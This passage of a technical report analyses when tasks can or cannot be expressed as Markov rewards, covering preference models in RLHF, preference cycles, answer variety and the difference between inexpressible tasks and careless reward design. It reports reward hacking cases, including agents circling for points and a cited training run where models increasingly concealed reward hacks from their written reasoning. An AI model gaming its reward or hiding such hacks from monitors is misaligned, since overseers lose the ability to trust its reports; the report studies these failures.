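G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The program learns the reward R, the hidden memory h and its update rule δ together, using only a score for each complete run. The researchers tested this on five tasks. In four of them, an agent had to reach a treasure, and its state contained only its position. The fifth was a spacecraft that had to land, wait and take off again. These are the average squared errors in predicting a run's score, for a model without memory and for their best design overall:

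| Task | What else the reward depends on | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | Where the treasure has moved to | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | Whether the agent has collected a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | How long the agent has charged | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Lunar Lander | How long the craft has been on the pad | 2.3 | 0.5 |

An agent that also received the learned memory performed nearly as well as one that had the true reward and the true hidden state. An agent with the true reward but no memory did poorly.

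But all the scores came from programmed reward functions that the researchers had deliberately made depend on history. The results show that a program can recover memory from scores that depend on it, but leave open whether people's scores do. Early and colleagues add that with real people, the memory could represent a quirk of judgement, such as giving too much weight to the peak and the end of an experience. Alice may not want Bob to optimise for such a quirk.

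### Which preference model people follow

Later work has mostly looked for better ways to infer a Markov reward from people's choices. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car. In one, it heads for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because nothing bad has happened so far. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which in a predictable environment is

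regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the best value available from a state. Suppose a crash costs 50 and a scrape costs 1. The first car starts with a value of 0 and ends with −50, so its regret is 50. The second starts with −1, pays 1 for the scrape and ends with 0, so its regret is 0. In their study, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned from it led to better behaviour.

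Modeling preferences by regret instead of partial return doesn't help with an inexpressible task, because regret is still computed from a Markov reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that the two preference models coincide for full trajectories that begin and end in the same states, if the transitions are deterministic. In the two-state task, every two-step clip starts and ends in the left state, so comparing clips by regret gives the same results as comparing them by partial return, and fits people's choices just as badly.

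Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could change how people choose. Participants learned the rewards in a delivery game and then compared routes. Displaying each route's partial return or regret shifted choices significantly towards the displayed measure. Training people to calculate either measure also shifted choices in the same game. In a different game, only the training in partial return had a significant effect, but partial return still described the trained group's choices less well than regret described an untrained group's.

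Even the wording of the question affected people's choices. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return, with nine people in each group. In a game with random transitions, a question meant to make people consider expected outcomes moved choices significantly towards regret. A reward fitted to such choices therefore partly reflects the question's wording.

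*SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret. It requires people to understand only what happens under the policy they are judging, whereas regret requires them to know what the best policy would achieve.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) fitted value functions to 876 corrections that 120 people had made while supervising a robot arm, then used the sequence of recent values to forecast when a person would step in. Shuffling that sequence made the forecasts significantly worse for five of the six models. The order of events therefore affects when people intervene, but this may be only because they wait until they are sure that something is wrong, which would imply little about their goals.

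*RLAF* (2025) learns history-dependent rewards from preferences generated by a small automaton, without human labels. It proves that the resulting policy is close to optimal under certain assumptions. Such rewards can therefore be learned, but these studies contain little direct evidence of how often people's goals require them.

### Language models already have the history

In RLHF for language models, people usually compare complete answers to a prompt. The reward model takes the prompt and the whole answer as input. If Alice wants an answer to define each technical term before using it, the reward model has all the text it needs to check whether it does.

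Such a reward can even be written as a sum over steps. A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, so the natural state is the prompt plus the text so far. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that any score h for a complete answer can be split up this way:

reward for token t = h(text up to t) − h(text up to t − 1)

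The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in the reward that Bowling and colleagues construct for an agent with perfect memory. The split requires only that the model's features distinguish one partial text from another.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single decision, so the different preference models largely agree. The missing-memory problem can return in a long conversation if the reward model receives only the latest message. For example, it can't penalise an answer in miles if the user asked for kilometres ten messages earlier. Including the earlier messages fixes that, but some goals can't be expressed as a reward even with the full transcript, because they break one of the first four preference axioms or depend on facts that the transcript doesn't contain.

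### Pooled preferences that form a cycle

Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, and a reward could match any one of these rankings. But when Alice pools the choices, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

Dong and colleagues use these probabilities to show why no reward fits. Under the usual formula, the difference between two rewards must equal the log-odds of the choice, log(p/(1 − p)), which is log 2 when p = 2/3:

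r(A) − r(B) = log 2

r(B) − r(C) = log 2

r(C) − r(A) = log 2

The left-hand sides add up to 0 whatever the rewards are, but the right-hand sides add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split every time. Its average log loss, which training minimises, is about 0.057 higher than that of a perfect prediction.

They then split this excess loss into two parts. A reward model first converts an answer into a list of features, called an embedding, and then turns the features into a score. If two answers have the same features, they must receive the same score. Hence

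excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss is the information lost by merging different answers. The agreement cost measures how far the reward's predictions are from the choice probabilities that remain after merging.

In the example, an embedding with one feature merges A and C. People prefer A to B with probability 2/3 and C to B with probability 1/3. These average to 1/2, so the cycle disappears and the whole 0.057 is embedding loss. Adding a second feature separates all three answers, so the embedding loss falls to 0 and the whole 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

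Dong and colleagues prove that, as an embedding gets richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They tested this on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They derive a similar result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

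A richer embedding that keeps every distinction the poorer one made also allows every reward the poorer one allowed, so its lowest possible total loss can't be higher. Each larger embedding in the synthetic experiments kept those distinctions, so any rise in total loss there must come from imperfect fitting, which is a real problem in practice but separate from the cycle.

How often do cycles occur? *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of at least one is no lower than

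1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and n is the number of answers. (Dong and colleagues describe the probability as growing with the number of annotators, but n counts answers.) The proof assumes that each annotator draws a ranking at random, either uniformly or with some answers favoured. Real annotators agree far more than uniformly random rankings would, so that version of the bound is a poor guide to real data, much like the random tasks in Abel and colleagues' experiment.

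*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The "voters", though, were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a language model's repeated choices can form cycles too, and that a mixture of several consistent orderings predicts the choices better. This second finding matters if Alice uses a language model as the annotator.

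The harm from a cycle depends on what Alice wanted. Equal rewards seem reasonable if no answer wins a majority against both of the others. But she may want Bob's answers to do as well as possible against any alternative. Choosing among A, B and C at random wins half the time against each, whereas always giving A loses to C two-thirds of the time. Equal rewards give Bob no reason to prefer choosing at random.

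### Variety across answers

Many goals for language models concern a set of answers as a whole. Alice might want a story-writing model to begin its stories in many different ways. No single opening is wrong, so a reward that scores each story separately can't express this goal, for the same reason that a reward couldn't express a fair draw for the concert ticket.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which preserves some variety. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two openings start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. The first appears 88% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 98% of the time with λ = 0.05. A small difference in reward can therefore remove most of the variety, even if Alice barely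 cares which opening she gets.

Alice could instead score a batch of stories together, which would give the reward function the necessary information. She could also use an objective that depends on the whole distribution of answers. Subramani and colleagues include several objectives of this kind among their 17 formalisms, such as arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure.

### Facts outside the transcript

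If a travel assistant tells a user that a hotel is open and the transcript contains no evidence either way, the reward model must give the claim the same score whether it is true or false. If such claims are right 80% of the time, the best the model can do is score them by that average.

When the robot crossed a floor that might be wet, an average penalty was good enough because the robot couldn't detect the moisture either. But a language model may have information that the reward model lacks. If Bob's training data showed that the hotel had closed, Bob would still earn the same reward for saying it was open. If users prefer good news, the false answer might even earn a higher reward.

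More comparisons of the same transcripts can't fix this. Alice has to add the missing fact to what the reward model receives, for example by checking the hotel's website or asking the user afterwards whether it was open.

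## How inexpressibility differs from careless reward design

When a travel assistant sends a guest to a closed hotel, the guest can't tell what went wrong in the assistant's design. Perhaps the engineers never thought of checking its claims against the hotel's website, or perhaps no reward they could have written would have prevented the mistake. We can separate these cases by asking whether a designer with unlimited care, time and knowledge would still fail, given this state and form of reward.

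If she would, no suitable reward exists and the task is inexpressible. If she would succeed, the real designer fell short for some other reason:

| Why the reward is wrong | Would the ideal designer fail too? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No reward expresses the task | Yes | Circling the ring in either direction |
| One exists but costs too much to find or state | No | Ranking policies with rewards of only 0 and 1 |
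| One exists for each environment but none for all | Only if one reward has to serve them all | Working in the cellar only if it has stairs |
| One exists and the designer wrote another | No | Paying a racing boat for hitting targets |

The test needs a definite task. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that misspecification is inevitable because human preferences are vague and depend on context, and because even one person rarely has a coherent utility function. They call the true goal "inexpressible in mathematical terms", using the word much more broadly than this report does. Circling a pillar is easy to express in mathematics, but it cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards for cells and directions. The ideal designer could resolve vagueness by thinking longer about what she wants. If her preferences are cyclic, however, no reward fits them unless she changes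 them.

### One reward, two different faults

Suppose Alice wants the robot, Bob, to keep moving around the ring, so she gives a reward of 1 for every step. With γ = 0.9, circling has a discounted return of 10. Every other policy, such as shuttling between two cells, has the same return, so Bob has no reason to circle.

Anyone who watched Bob shuttle would notice the mistake. If Alice wanted only clockwise circling, she could fix it by no longer rewarding counterclockwise steps. If she would accept either direction, fixing it is much harder. Suppose Bob shuttles between cells 0 and 1, and she stops rewarding the counterclockwise step out of cell 1. Shuttling there now earns only 5.26, but Bob can walk one cell further and shuttle between cells 1 and 2 for the full 10. Meanwhile, counterclockwise circling has dropped to 9.16 because it includes the unrewarded step once a lap.

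She could go on patching forever. The reason is easiest to see in the long-run average reward per step. There are sixteen kinds of step, and the two circling policies together use each kind once per lap. There are also eight ways to shuttle, one for each pair of neighbouring cells, and each uses two kinds of step. Together they use all sixteen kinds once as well. Hence

average over the eight shuttles = (sum of all sixteen rewards) / 16 = average over the two circles

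Whenever Alice takes reward away from the shuttles, she therefore takes it away from the circles too. The best shuttle always earns at least as much per step as the worse of the two circles.

The reward and the robot's shuttling are the same in both stories, and only the task differs, so an engineer can't diagnose the fault from the reward and the behaviour alone.

Careful reward design still matters when a task is inexpressible. Rewarding Bob only for clockwise steps doesn't express the task "circle in either direction", but it does make his best policy an acceptable one. If he is rewarded for every step, he ends up with an acceptable policy only by chance, and only two of the 256 policies circle.

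### Rewards that are too costly to find

If rewards can be any real numbers, the linear program of Abel and colleagues efficiently finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. Their Theorem 4.5 shows that the problem becomes NP-hard when rewards must come from a finite set. The proof uses rewards of 0 and 1 that depend only on the next state.

The proof turns a logic puzzle, known to be NP-hard, into a reward-design problem. The puzzle asks whether several variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition names three variables and requires either that at least one is true or that at least one is false.

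In the matching environment, Bob makes one choice and lands in an end state worth 0 or 1. Alice's comparisons then encode the puzzle:

- Two actions lead to one fixed end state each. Alice ranks the first action below the second, so the first must be worth 0 and the second 1.
- Each variable has a "true" end state and a "false" one, and an action that reaches either with equal probability. She ranks this action strictly between the first two, so exactly one of the variable's end states is worth 1.
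- For a condition that at least one of three variables is true, an action leads to their "true" states with equal probability. She ranks it above the action worth 0.
- For a condition that at least one is false, the same kind of action has to rank below the action worth 1.

A reward of 0s and 1s fits all her comparisons exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (The published proof sends the last kind of action to the "false" states, which would again require a true variable. Sending it to the "true" states fixes this.)

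If Alice can use real numbers, there is no puzzle to solve. She can give every variable's end states a reward of 0.5, and all her comparisons come out right. The difficulty comes entirely from the form of the reward, so the test has to hold that form fixed. If the puzzle has no solution, Alice's task is inexpressible with 0s and 1s but expressible with real numbers. If it has one, the ideal designer finds it, while a real designer with 60 variables might face 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. Pass-or-fail grading also uses only two values, but NP-hardness describes the worst case, and few grading schemes are likely to contain a hard logic puzzle.

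### Rewards that are too costly to state

A reward can also be too long to write down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a lower bound on how much information a safe reward must carry about what the designer wants. The designer's true reward gives each outcome a number from −1 to 1, and a very capable agent, which knows its environment, maximises a proxy for it. The bound is

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(v, b)

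Here v is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. The baseline b is roughly the true reward that results when the agent maximises something unrelated to it. For the outcome that is easiest to bring about, p is the probability that a capable agent could do so, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

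D(v, b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

For example, if v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison provides at most one bit, so a designer relying on such comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them.

The factor 1/p appears because any one safe outcome may be unattainable in the environment the agent faces. The designer therefore needs to identify about 1/p safe outcomes before one is likely to be attainable.

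The paper suggests a requirement of millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent that runs a company's software, which seems too high. The estimate starts from the size of a complete description of one outcome, but the bound counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which are far fewer unless safe outcomes are astronomically rare. The theorem also assumes that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes but none between them, which is still very different from how people's preferences work.

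Even if the bound is as large as the paper suggests, it is a bound on effort. The paper assumes that a true reward exists, so a designer with unlimited time could write it out. According to the paper, designers can usually patch any particular failure once they have identified it, and the difficulty is listing all the possible failures in advance. In the ring, by contrast, Alice can easily list all 254 bad policies but still can't patch them away.

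### One reward for several environments

Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.7 that some tasks have a reward that works in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them. In their example, Bob moves from a starting state to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Alice wants him to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2.

In the first environment, action 1 keeps him where he is and action 2 switches him to the other state. If he does as Alice wants, he ends up in state 1 and stays there, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 expresses the task. In the second environment, the two actions have swapped effects. The same policy now takes him to state 2 and keeps him there, so Alice needs the opposite reward. No reward that depends only on the state works in both environments.

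The restriction to the state matters, because Alice could otherwise pay 1 for action 1 in state 1 and for action 2 in state 2, which expresses the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspected that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions too. The two-state task from earlier supplies one. Suppose Alice ranks policy 22 first, ties 12 with 21, and ranks 11 last. Write L and R for how much more she pays for action 2 than for action 1 on the left and on the right. With γ = 0.9, the tie requires:

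| Environment | Discounted visits to left and right | Tie between 12 and 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob alternates between left and right | 5.26 and 4.74 | L = 0.9 R |
| Bob leaves the left after one step and stays on the right | 1 and 9 | L = 9 R |

Either condition is easy to meet alone, but both hold only if L and R are zero, which ties all four policies.

Skalse and Abate reach the same result for goals about what remains possible. In the earlier two-house example, Alice wants Bob in the cellar only if it has stairs, and no single reward on states and actions works for both houses.

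The ideal designer can succeed here if she knows which house the robot will enter, because she can write the reward for that house. If the same reward must go into both houses, she fails even if she knows everything about them. The two houses then behave like one large environment whose state omits which house the robot is in, and the task is inexpressible in that environment. So an engineer who blames a failure on an unknown environment should say whether anyone could have identified the environment in time.

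### What caused the documented failures

The best-known failures belong in the table's last row. In the racing game CoastRunners, the designers wanted a boat to finish the course quickly but rewarded it for hitting targets. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe how the boat learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing a lap. They also describe a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle the goal instead of reaching it.

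The boat resembles the robot on the ring only superficially. Suitable rewards existed for both the boat and the cyclist, but the designers wrote different ones. A race has one right direction, and even on the ring, rewarding only clockwise steps makes clockwise circling the best policy. The boat's designers could also have rewarded finishing and applied a small penalty for each second. The cyclist's designers could have penalized moving away as much as they rewarded moving closer.

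Marklund and colleagues trace many such failures to treating means as ends. Their main example has three states. An agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay indefinitely or go on to the goal, where the reward is M, and then return to the common state.

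Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. Going for the goal every time earns an average of 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer thinks of the intermediate state as progress and gives it a reward of 0.2 instead of −1:

| Behaviour | Average under the designer's reward | Average under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go for the goal every time | 0.198 | 0.186 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 0.200 | −1 |

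The agent now stays in the intermediate state permanently, which is the worst it could do under the true reward. The error is small compared with the 20 points at the goal, but it matters because the agent can collect the small reward at every step and can reach the goal only about once every hundred steps.

Learned rewards can have the same flaw. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge a single move by the value of the state it leads to, the standard fitting method learns that value, up to a constant, instead of the reward. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. But a correct reward exists, so the ideal designer would succeed by changing the method.

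A small Google training run also seems to belong in the last row. According to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026), training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in that reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

None of these sources reports a failure in practice caused by a task that no Markov reward could express. Abel et al. and Skalse and Abate, who proved many of the impossibility results, don't report one either. The closest cases are experiments in which researchers deliberately hid the memory that a reward depended on.

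This absence is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Many of the recorded failures come from games, where the score or the finishing line shows that something has gone wrong. A game with a score has a true reward, so a failure to maximise that score can't be a case of inexpressibility. In other settings, an inexpressible task would probably look like an ordinary bug. The team would see the robot shuttling, adjust the reward, see it shuttle somewhere else, and eventually add a feature to the state or settle for one direction. They would have no reason to report that no reward could express the original task.

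### Matching the remedy to the cause

Review and iteration work well when the designer wrote the wrong reward. Somebody sees the boat going in circles and changes what it earns points for. They work less well when the full reward is too long to state, because each patch removes only one failure. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. It might keep encouraging short abstentions without ever curing anyone. Its makers would fix that and then find it pursuing some other intermediate step.

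*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests two remedies for a reward that is too long to state. One is to keep updating the reward while the agent works, by giving feedback and letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The other is to limit how hard the agent optimises, by stopping training early or keeping the agent close to its starting behaviour. The paper proves that even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it gently enough. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies do better than others in the actual environment. Maier and colleagues also want to limit optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm.

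Limiting optimization can backfire when no reward can express the task. On the ring with the clockwise reward, stopping optimization early can leave Bob shuttling back and forth, even though he would have ended up circling if it had finished. Keeping him close to an acceptable starting policy would be safer.

Better features help when the state leaves out something the task depends on. Adding the last direction makes circling expressible, and adding a feature for the stairs lets one reward work in both houses. But better features don't correct carelessness. If Alice adds the direction and still gives a reward of 1 for every step, shuttling is still worth 10. She also has to set 34 numbers instead of 16, which gives her more chances to get one wrong.

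When no extra feature can fix the problem, as with a fair draw for the concert ticket, the remedy is a different objective. Skalse and Abate conclude that careful reward specification isn't always enough, and that designers must then use other methods, such as multi-objective ones. Such methods would not have helped with the boat, because a designer who thinks that hitting targets amounts to racing could just as easily write a constraint that requires the boat to hit targets.

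Review usually takes the least effort, so it makes sense for Alice to start there. If every correction moves the failure somewhere else, she should ask whether she would accept two different behaviours but not a mixture of them. If so, she should stop adjusting the reward values and look at the state, or run the linear program on a small model of the task.

### The designer also chooses the state

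One objection is that inexpressibility may just be carelessness at an earlier stage. Alice usually decides what the state contains, and she could have recorded the robot's last direction. Leaving it out looks like the same kind of design mistake as forgetting to penalise a collision.

Abel and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that Alice receives the environment with its states and actions already fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a theorem, but it doesn't excuse an engineer who can add a sensor. The objection holds for the ring. If recording the direction is very easy, a careful designer would have done it, so the robot's shuttling is partly the designer's fault.

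The designer can still use the distinction to decide what to change. She can apply the test twice, first with the state fixed and then with the state free to change. On the ring, the ideal designer fails the first time and succeeds the second, so the fault lies in the state and more work on the reward would not help. With the racing boat, the ideal designer succeeds both times, so the reward needs fixing.

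Some features are unavailable to any designer. A robot may have no room for a moisture sensor, or privacy rules may forbid keeping a record of earlier conversations. In these cases the designer cannot add the missing feature to the state, so it would be unfair to call the result careless.

For other goals, adding information to the state doesn't help. A reward can't express a regulator's limit on a taxi company's expected accident rate, even if it depends on the complete history. Even an ideal designer would fail with or without that history, so a missing feature can't explain the failure.

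Including Bob's policy, with all its probabilities, in the state would not rescue the objection. Bob would then choose part of his starting state whenever he chose a policy, which a Markov decision process doesn't allow. The reward at every step could be Alice's score for that policy, and nothing would be inexpressible, but this would be a different way of stating an objective. Alice would have to know how to score every policy before she could use it.
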